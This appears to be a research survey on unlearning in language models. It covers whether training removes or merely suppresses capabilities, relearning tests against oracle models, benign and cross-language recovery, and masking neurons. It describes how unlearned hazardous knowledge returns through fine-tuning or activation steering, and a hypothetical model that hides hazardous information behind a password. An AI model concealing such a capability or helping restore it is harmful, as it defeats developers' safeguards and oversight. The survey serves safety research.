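# Suppressing or removing unwanted capabilities in language models, and what happens when a model is trained against a detector

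## What it means to remove a capability rather than hide it

Large language models learn some things from their training text that their developers don't want them to learn, such as how to break into a computer network or write abuse. Developers usually respond with more training, after which the model stops giving the unwanted answers. The training may have destroyed the mechanism that produced those answers, which is *removal*, or it may have left the mechanism intact and only blocked it from affecting the output, which is *suppression*. The difference matters because a suppressed capability can return in response to an odd prompt, or after a little training by anyone who has a copy of the model.

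Much of the evidence comes from research on *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove specified knowledge or skills from a model and keep the rest. Deeb and Roger observed in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that it had long been unclear whether such methods remove information from a model or only make it harder to access. There is similar uncertainty about training against a detector, meaning any monitor that flags unwanted behaviour. The behaviour may stop, or it may continue where the detector misses it.

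### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units, that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model computes these probabilities, and they then stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

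At any layer, the activations for one token form a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Anthropic (2025) describes *features* as the interpretable building blocks of a model's computation and *circuits* as the processes by which features interact. Researchers commonly represent a feature as a direction in activation space. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length one in the feature's direction, the dot product h·v gives the feature's strength for that token. Researchers use directions because concepts need not line up with individual neurons. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one large class of neurons gives as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which researchers built to extract features.

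A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained probes to detect toxic text at several layers of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe is a logistic regression whose coefficients give a direction for toxicity at that layer. The directions from different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so no single direction works for the whole network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

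In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *safety fine-tuning* only when the aim is a safer model. *Reinforcement learning* rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often include a term that compares the model's output probabilities, P, with those of a reference model, Q. This term is usually the *KL divergence*, the sum over all possible tokens of P·log(P/Q), which is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. Used as a penalty, it keeps the model close to the reference.

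### Capabilities and traits

A *capability* is something a model can do when suitably prompted or briefly trained, whether or not it normally does it. A *trait* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving or flattering. The two can vary separately. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who call traits propensities, imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but makes poor assignments because of a bias about age or gender, which more skill would not correct.

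They also put the contrast into mathematics. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a trait, success requires a level between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the chance becomes, up to a scaling factor,

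P = σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which rises and then falls. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth the most on average, $15. A reckless model takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the ten dollars, though both may be able to do the sum.

To show that a capability is gone, someone has to try hard to elicit it and fail. Removing a habit such as flattery means removing whatever produced it, and it doesn't matter if the model can still write a flattering letter on request.

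Removing toxicity may also require different training from removing hazardous knowledge. A common way to unlearn hazardous knowledge is to push the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. Atil and colleagues used this kind of objective against toxicity in four models of seven to eight billion weights, and toxic output fell by only 2–3%. When they then trained the activations on toxic text to be at right angles to the probe's direction, at nine layers at once, toxic output fell by 6–24%. This is good evidence that knowledge and toxicity respond to different training, but it doesn't show whether either was removed.

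### A circuit and its gate

A toy example makes the distinction exact. Picture a model in which one circuit computes an answer c(x) to the prompt x, and a single number g, the gate, multiplies that answer before it reaches the output:

y = g · c(x).

A toy model outputs g · c(x), where c is a circuit that does multiplication and g is a gate. For "7 × 8" the circuit computes 56, and with g = 1 the model outputs 56. Setting g to 0 makes the output 0 for every question, but the circuit's weights are unchanged, and setting g back to 1 restores the model's ability to multiply. Wiping the circuit while leaving g at 1 makes c(x) itself 0 for every x. The gated model and the wiped model give identical outputs on any list of questions.

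The two models respond differently to training. Suppose we train each on the single example "7 × 8 = 56" to reduce the error E = ½(g·c(x) − 56)². In the gated model, the slope of E with respect to g is (g·c(x) − 56)·c(x), which at g = 0 is −56², or −3,136, so training pushes strongly to open the gate. The slope with respect to any weight w inside the circuit is (g·c(x) − 56)·g·∂c/∂w, which at g = 0 is zero. The first training step therefore moves only the gate, and a step of the right size puts g back at 1. The model then answers "6 × 9" and "12 × 12" too, although it wasn't trained on them. In the wiped model, moving the gate has no effect, since any number times 0 is 0. Training has to rebuild the circuit, which takes many examples. Deeb and Roger use the same logic in a test where they give an attacker some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove and see whether others come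 back.

At least one real system has something close to a gate. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that has a separate component, a "sink", for knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The model continues a sentence about the Dursleys with Hogwarts when the sink is on, and with city council business when it is off. With the sink off, it also scores the same as a retrained comparison model on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. Switching the sink off closes the gate but leaves the knowledge in the model file, while deleting the sink from the file would remove the knowledge, provided that it isn't stored anywhere else.

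The toy example can mislead here because ordinary models have no clear boundary between the mask and the knowledge it hides. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the common picture of fine-tuning as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because fine-tuning updates the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills. In a real network, then, g stands for many small changes spread through the weights, and no one can simply read off which ones to reverse. The objection is right that the mask is not a separate part, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone, because an update can change the weights that store a fact and still leave the fact easy to recover.

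*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) generalizes this point by dividing a model into a backbone, which computes the internal activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to some sensitive content S, such as the answer to a question, can put a very low upper limit on the information about S in the output. But the information about S in the activations has a lower limit that is above zero and depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder alone cannot remove S from the model. The argument does not rule out removing S by changing the backbone.

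The word *ablation* can refer to either removing a capability or hiding it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), researchers ablate the parameters that correspond to one capability, and the deletion is lasting if the model is then distributed without them. In *inference-time ablation*, the weights stay as they are, and researchers delete a feature from the activations while the model runs, replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the feature's unit direction. The feature returns when they stop subtracting. Inference-time ablation helps researchers find out what a feature does, but whoever runs the model can turn it off, which limits its use as a safeguard.

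### Removal measured against an oracle model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares models to test whether a capability has been removed, so the test doesn't need a labelled circuit to inspect. The *reference model* has both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities. The *oracle model* is pretrained on the same data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability, so it never learns that capability. To measure how much of the capability is latent in an unlearned model, Lee and colleagues fine-tune it briefly on the unwanted material at several learning rates and take the highest score it reaches. The capability has been removed if it is as hard to bring back as it is in the oracle. Matching the oracle's answers is not enough. Lee and colleagues trained a model to near-perfect agreement with its oracle, and it still relearned the unwanted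 capability much faster than the oracle learned it.

The standard has to be relative because any capable model can relearn what was removed. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games that included replies to check, but did not train them to predict those replies. When later trained to predict them, the models reached a set level of competence with 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needs from scratch, or 3.1–7.5% counting a short warm-up. As a control, Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct moves by a fixed rule. The scrambled version was no harder to learn from scratch, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for it as for the true version, so their head start came from what they had learned about chess rather than from a general readiness to learn.

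The head start also grew as the models improved. Fast relearning alone therefore does not prove that hidden machinery remains, and the oracle must match the unlearned model in size and general skill. The growing head start also means that even perfect removal gives less protection in a better model.

Good behaviour on ordinary prompts is much weaker evidence than any of this because, as the gate showed, two models can give the same answers to every question in a test while one of them keeps the whole circuit. The gate may also depend on the prompt. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that appears to forget hazardous information on most prompts but produces it when the prompt contains a password. No test with ordinary questions would reveal this. The essay argues that fine-tuning can serve as a test because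 it is very hard to make a model resist fine-tuning by a determined attacker. If someone found a way to do that while keeping the information behind the password, slow recovery of the capability during fine-tuning would no longer be evidence of removal.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning by the adversaries they withstand. The weakest is behavioural suppression, which holds under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts. The survey places most gradient-based methods at this level. The next is attenuation, which weakens the knowledge but may allow partial recovery. The strongest is true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with the weights, and which the survey calls an open challenge. These levels are useful, but the survey defines true forgetting as behaving like a model trained from scratch without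 the material, and that has to include behaviour under further training as well as answers to prompts. Otherwise, the oracle-matched model of Lee and colleagues would qualify.

### Deleting records, and settling for suppression

Unlearning originally aimed to remove data from models rather than capabilities. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often read it as applying to models trained on those data. Under that reading, unlearning targets a set of records and succeeds if the resulting model is equivalent to one retrained without them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers call such retraining the "gold standard". Some training schemes, known as exact unlearning, give the same guarantee with less retraining.

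This kind of equivalence is weak evidence of what the model can do. If developers delete one phone number from the training data and retrain, the new model may still produce that number because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Likewise, a model retrained without a scientific paper on designing viruses may still be able to describe the method if the rest of the corpus teaches it. When the goal is to remove a capability, Lee and colleagues point out, the forget set is a collection of examples of what the model should no longer be able to do, and these need not come from its training data. Conversely, a model that never outputs a person's address may satisfy that person but still not comply with a law that requires deletion.

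Some researchers are content with suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, classifies methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods change the weights, typically by gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the unwanted material. Suppression-intended methods aim only to keep the material out of the output, and they can act on the prompt, the model's internal activations or the scores from which it picks the next token. The survey defends suppression on practical grounds, since thorough removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and can damage the model's other abilities, and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Sorting methods by intention is reasonable, but a method intended to erase c may only close g.

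Whether suppression is enough depends on who might want the capability back. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough in some legal settings, and they think it can matter whether someone has to use the system in an atypical, adversarial way to expose the material. Suppression sometimes requires the knowledge that removal would take away. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably has to have learned what Spiderman looks like. A company that keeps its weights private can put such a filter between the model and its users, but a filter is easier to avoid when the weights are public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters that run at deployment. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and can fine-tune it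 to try to remove the remaining censorship.

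## How quickly unlearned capabilities return

In a *relearning test*, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model and measure how fast the lost capability returns. With common unlearning methods, it usually returns quickly, though the speed depends on the method and the fine-tuning text.

### Three unlearning losses

Unlearning uses a *forget set* of text that shows what the model should lose and a *retain set* that shows what it should keep. Each method defines a loss, a number the model is trained to minimize, with one term for each set. Lee and colleagues compared three methods, which differ mainly in the forget term.

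*Gradient difference* reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set:

L = −L_forget + L_retain.

Both terms are cross-entropies, which are averages of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. Lowering L makes the correct token less likely in the forget set and more likely in the retain set. L_forget can rise without limit. In a small bilingual model of English and Korean, a hundred steps of gradient difference at the highest learning rate Lee and colleagues tried raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 5.08.

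*Entropy maximisation* trains the model to guess blindly on the forget set:

L = L_uniform + L_retain,

where L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. This term reaches its minimum when the guessing is perfectly blind. In the same model it raised the loss on Korean to 12.4. The model's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, and a uniform guess among them has a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. A loss of 35 is far worse than that, so gradient difference had made the model confidently wrong about Korean, which is not the same as ignorant of it.

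*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, acts on the activations:

L = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖².

Here h(x) is the model's activation vector for a forget text x at certain layers, u is a random direction, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. The second term keeps the activations for a retain text x′ close to h₀(x′), their values in the original model, and α is the weight of this term.

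These methods need very little training. In a second model, which could do arithmetic, ten steps of entropy maximisation cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 80%, or to 0.5% with a learning rate about four times higher.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

In early relearning tests, researchers fine-tuned a model on the forgotten material and counted the steps until its score recovered. In 2024 Deeb and Roger objected that this count had no reliable baseline, since a model that needs a hundred steps could be recovering old facts or learning them again. They designed a test using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. After making a model unlearn all the facts, they retrained it on four fifths of them and asked about the rest. Retraining can't teach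 the remaining fifth, so any of those facts the model recovers must still have been in its weights.

They also gave an exact definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the true answer. If θ stands for the weights after the original training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, then the method has removed the fact if and only if

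I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. No one can compute this for a real language model, so accuracy on the held-out facts stands in for it.

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to the open model Llama 3 8B. Their main results include only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. They defined the *recovery rate* as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate isn't corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so the share of the knowledge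 that returned was probably somewhat lower, but most of it did return.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, taught them to the model and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was high again for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Blind guessing among four options gives at least 25%, so little or nothing had come back. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

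They also checked that the test works when the knowledge is certainly still there. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, even though unlearning hadn't changed the layers that learned them. Retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

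This design works only when the facts are independent of each other. A model that practises half of a skill such as coding will get better at the other half, so a relearning test for skills needs a different control.

### Relearning against an oracle

Lee and colleagues used an oracle model as the control. For the language experiment, they pretrained a model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. For the arithmetic experiment, a model of 300 million weights learned all four operations along with some English text, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

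They then trained the full model to copy its oracle by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material. This is an idealised form of unlearning, since real developers have no oracle to copy. They trained a second student, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle in the same way. The divergence fell close to zero for both students, so all three models gave nearly the same outputs in English and Korean.

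Finally, they fine-tuned the three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and measuring the loss every five steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division, and it held at every learning rate in both experiments.

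Some of the first student's progress may be new learning, since the 500 steps contain about eight million tokens of Korean, which would teach any model something. The oracle trained on the same amount of Korean, so its progress shows how much a model learns from that text when it starts with none. Only the first student's extra speed needs another explanation. Copying the oracle does not explain it, because the second student had copied the oracle too and was slow. Better general language skill is also an unlikely cause, since all three models performed alike in English. The remaining difference is that the first student's weights had been through Korean pretraining, and matching the oracle's outputs had not undone it.

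The toy model with a gate shows a possible reason. Once training closes the gate, the outputs are right, so further training on outputs doesn't change the circuit. Real networks are much messier, but the same could happen in them to some degree.

Lee and colleagues found that models unlearned with the three ordinary losses also relearned quickly, and that distilling them into a newly initialized model made relearning much slower.

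The oracle is an imperfect control because it saw half as much text in pretraining as the full model, and more training of any kind might help a network learn. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a more closely matched comparison in speech models. The models learned German, switched to another language as an adopted child might, and later learned German again. The control models followed the same sequence but started with English instead of German. The models that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps, so their advantage came from German itself and not from early language learning in general.

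Long training on other material may erase more than brief unlearning does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied models that learned English and French together and then continued on English alone. At first, coherent context improved their predictions of French text as much as their predictions of English text. By the end of the English-only training, the benefit for French had fallen almost to the level of a model that had never seen the language. A model trained only on English still needed less data to learn French than a model starting from scratch, so general skill gave a head start, as it did with the chess models.

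### Recovery from unrelated text

Unlearned material sometimes returns after a model is fine-tuned on text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call *benign relearning*. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, was fine-tuned on general descriptions of the characters and then reproduced the passage. The shared subject could explain this, and results from BLUR, a benchmark for benign relearning, seemed to confirm it. Fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter restored the most unlearned material, text about wizards in general restored less, and "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the least.

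However, the BLUR comparison was flawed because the sets of text differed in size, and one pass through a larger set means more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the filler restored about as much as the text about Harry Potter.

They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject. To measure this, they defined the similarity of two strings as

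Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other and |s| is the length of s. Identical strings score 1.

The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a Llama 2 model that had learned the whole benchmark, made it unlearn ten authors and tested it with target questions asking for those authors' full names. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

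The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. One was gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even many steps of fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored nothing, although those questions include the missing names. A few steps on questions about other authors' names brought the missing ones back. Unlearning may have suppressed answers to one form of question, so that practice on any question of that form restored them. This explanation also fits the paper's finding that paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning made benign relearning much weaker.

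In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a concept from very small networks whose weights they could interpret directly, and fine-tuning on unrelated material brought it back. This could happen if more or less random changes to the weights made the concept identifiable again, or if the new training reversed the erasure. The researchers measured what fraction of the change in the weights ran parallel to the erasure. It was close to 1 in every scenario, which favours the second explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that training a language model on related text can raise the probability of answers that contain the forgotten knowledge, even if the text includes none of it. The theory applies only to knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning.

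Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not always restore unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied models unlearned by representation misdirection, fine-tuning on irrelevant samples failed to restore the knowledge, while a small number of relevant samples restored it fully. The relevant samples could come from a different field, as material on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity and vice versa.

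### Recovery across languages

A model that unlearns a fact in one language may still give the answer in another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then made it unlearn those about 1% of TOFU's fictional authors in the same language or a different one. A second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

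When the model had learned the facts in English, it scored 93 out of 100 on the authors it was meant to forget. Unlearning the facts in English lowered that score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German lowered it by only 17 and in Chinese by 7. Unlearning in English carried over better, at least to some languages. It lowered the score by 55 points, from 99, for facts learned in Turkish, and by 17 points for facts learned in Chinese. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, where forgetting often spread between related languages but could weaken considerably across languages and scripts.

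Xiang and colleagues also reversed much of the unlearning without retraining the model. They found a single direction in activation space that separated the unlearned model from the same model before unlearning, and adjusted the activations along it while the model ran. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. The weights never changed, so new learning can't explain this result. A single direction could hardly hold the answers to forty questions about two people's lives, so the answers must have come from the weights.

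### Recovery on a biology benchmark

Unlike facts about invented authors, the capabilities that developers most want to remove come from pretraining. The usual proxy for these is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, applied four unlearning methods to the biology part, then briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small set of held-out questions from the same field. One was their own, LOCUS, which changes only a small share of the weights, in the parts of the network that most affect the capability. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy, which was 64.8% before unlearning.

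| Unlearning method | No fine-tuning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Representation-based | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

After gradient ascent, 25 steps raised the score from 38.9% to 61.0%, recovering 85% of what the model had lost. Recovery was slower after LOCUS, with the model regaining a quarter of what it had lost in 25 steps and three quarters in 100. Das and Roy describe this as delayed recovery rather than deletion.

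This experiment had no oracle, so it doesn't show how much a model without the knowledge would have gained from the same fine-tuning. Some of the rise could be new learning, because some WMDP questions draw on the same pieces of information. Deeb and Roger had to filter the benchmark for this reason, but they still found a recovery rate above 88% on the filtered version, so new learning probably explains only a small part of the rise.

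Some of the recovery could also be repair of general damage. Fine-tuning a damaged model may restore its general ability to answer questions, which would raise its score even if none of the targeted knowledge came back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar scores can change a model in very different ways. Some updates affect general text about as much as the targeted material, while others affect neighbouring subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU left general text alone but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, about ten-thousand-fold on the targeted text and a hundredfold on text from the same fields that the model should have kept. In Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 56.8%, while LOCUS lowered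 it only to 64.9%, so part of the gap between the two methods' recovery speeds may come from repair.

### When the capability returns slowly

Relearning much faster than a matched oracle is strong evidence of suppression, but slow relearning is much weaker evidence of removal, because a test that no one has tried might still bring the capability back quickly. If Das and Roy had stopped after 25 steps, LOCUS would have looked close to removal. If Yoon and colleagues had fine-tuned only on questions about the ten authors' lives, they might have concluded that gradient ascent had erased the names.

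Deeb and Roger encountered this problem with a model that other researchers had treated to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. When they tried more learning rates and training lengths than they had used for other methods, the model recovered as well as the original model did with fine-tuning. Their own test can also miss facts that remain in the weights. Retraining on some facts reveals the others only if the same mechanism hides them all, so a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network could pass.

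The accuracy gained through relearning can also be misleading when two methods start from different accuracies. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 30% and relearning raises it to 60%, while another lowers it to 45% and relearning raises it to 62%. The second method shows the smaller gain, but its model ends up more accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving the model at every stage of unlearning and comparing versions with nearly the same accuracy before relearning. On both datasets, adding the paper's technique still led to lower accuracy after relearning, so some methods do resist recovery better than others.

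An oracle would be a better standard than another unlearned model, but building one requires repeating pretraining. Lee and colleagues could do that for models of 100 and 300 million weights, but their WMDP experiments used an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, so they compared unlearning methods only with one another.

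## What is left inside a model after unlearning

When an unlearned model regains a capability in a relearning test, it may have learned the capability anew rather than recovered what was left. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the model's weights and activations directly with those of the original, but they then have to show that the parts they inspect are the ones that produce the capability.

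### Vectors that encode a concept

Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In LLaMA 2 7B, each of these blocks stores about 11,000 vectors, and its output for a token is a weighted sum of them:

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are weights, and the coefficients m are activations. The model uses a matrix to convert its final activations into token scores. Multiplying a vector v by the same matrix scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often share a subject. For a vector that encodes Harry Potter, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand".

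Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used this method to build a benchmark called ConceptVectors. They searched the 352,256 MLP vectors in each of LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B, using GPT-4 to score how clearly each candidate's top tokens expressed a concept and reviewing the best ones by hand. As a causal check, they added random noise to each chosen vector and kept the vector only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that concept and left its answers about other concepts much the same. This left 285 vectors, 105 in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo.

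They then made the models unlearn the concepts. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA. Token overlap compares a vector's 200 top tokens before and after unlearning, and 1 means the two lists are identical. The last two columns use BLEU, a measure of shared wording, to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning, so 1 again means no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity of the vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
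|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer some answers to others, and MEMIT edits the weights of four MLP layers. Needle damages only the concept vector, so it works only if someone has already found that vector.

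The first three methods changed the model's answers greatly but barely changed the vectors. They also changed answers about other concepts almost as much, so a good part of the apparent forgetting was general damage. Needle, which altered a single vector, was far more selective. It lowered the score for answers about the concept to 0.532, whereas damaging a random vector left the score close to 1.

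But a score of 0.532 also means the new answers still shared much of their wording with the old ones, so Needle removed only part of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues think other weights probably encode the same concepts. They looked only at MLP layers, and attention layers may store facts too. They also deliberately chose concepts that a single vector encodes strongly, which favoured Needle.

The coefficients show how much the models still used these vectors. For ten concepts in LLaMA, the average coefficient on ordinary questions was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after direct preference optimisation. One kind of adversarial prompt raised the last two figures to 3.51 and 2.92, both above the original model's 2.50. In the toy model's terms, the vector belongs to the circuit and its coefficient is part of the gate, which unlearning had only partly closed.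 With Needle, adversarial prompts recovered almost nothing about these ten concepts, but Hong and colleagues had picked them because their vectors held an unusually large share of the knowledge.

### Neurons that mask the answer

After gradient difference, the average coefficient was only 14% lower, which can hardly explain so large a change in the answers. General damage explains some of it. Unlearning may also have added something that works against the stored knowledge. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this kind of opposition in models of three billion weights, which they made unlearn facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the answer as

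A = h · ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer that the model should forget. If A is positive, the neuron makes the answer more likely, and if A is negative, it makes the answer less likely.

Yang and colleagues found that most of the unlearning methods they tested increased neurons' negative influence on the answer by more than they reduced the positive influence, which is what erasing a fact should weaken. They call the neurons responsible for this increase *spurious unlearning neurons*, because these neurons mask the answer while the ones that encode it remain. After unlearning with gradient difference in Llama 3.2, the masking neurons were mostly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Positive influence fell only in the last layers. This fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning barely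 changed the activations in the first two thirds of a model's layers.

Yang and colleagues also converted activations from the middle of the network into token probabilities and checked whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. If the model had lost the fact, the correct answer would score higher half the time. After gradient difference, it scored higher only about 20% of the time in some layers, so the model must still have carried information about which answer was correct. An observer could use these low scores to infer the answer.

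One weakness of the influence score is that it can grow without any neuron changing its role. When a model chooses between two answers, the slope of an answer's probability P with respect to its raw score is P(1 − P), which is about 0.01 when P is 0.99 but 0.25 when P is 0.5. Both positive and negative influences can therefore grow when a nearly certain model becomes much less certain. Yang and colleagues did find, to their surprise, that positive influences also grew after unlearning with gradient difference.

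Their proposed remedy, SSIUU, provides a better test because it interferes with the supposed mask. It adds a penalty to the loss for gradient difference:

λ · Σ‖Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁‖.

The sum covers the neurons with negative influence, Aₜ is a neuron's influence at training step t, and λ is the penalty's weight. Training can still weaken the neurons that favour the answer, but the penalty raises the loss if training strengthens the neurons that oppose the answer.

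To test whether the forgotten facts would return, Yang and colleagues retrained the models on 30% of them and tested them on the rest, using only questions the models had got wrong after unlearning. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. After gradient difference, Llama 3.2 scored 55% and Qwen2.5 scored 43%, which showed that knowledge had returned. After SSIUU, they scored 14% and 29%, with no clear sign of recovery.

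SSIUU, which discourages masking, worked less well on TOFU's invented authors. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer's wording Llama reproduced. Retraining raised this from 19% to 52% after gradient difference and from 18% to 38% after SSIUU. Since SSIUU made recovery harder on both sets of facts, masking probably explains part of why knowledge returns, but some of the invented facts seem to have remained in the model.

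### Networks small enough to read

In a language model, an influence score can only estimate what a neuron does. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids this uncertainty by using two-layer networks whose weights researchers can read. Each network learns a logical formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

Each x is an input that can be true or false, and the network has to output "true" if every input in at least one bracket is true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for a concept. After training, the "positive" neurons have large weights on the inputs of the clauses they detect. The "negative" neurons lower the output when some inputs are true but no clause has all its inputs true.

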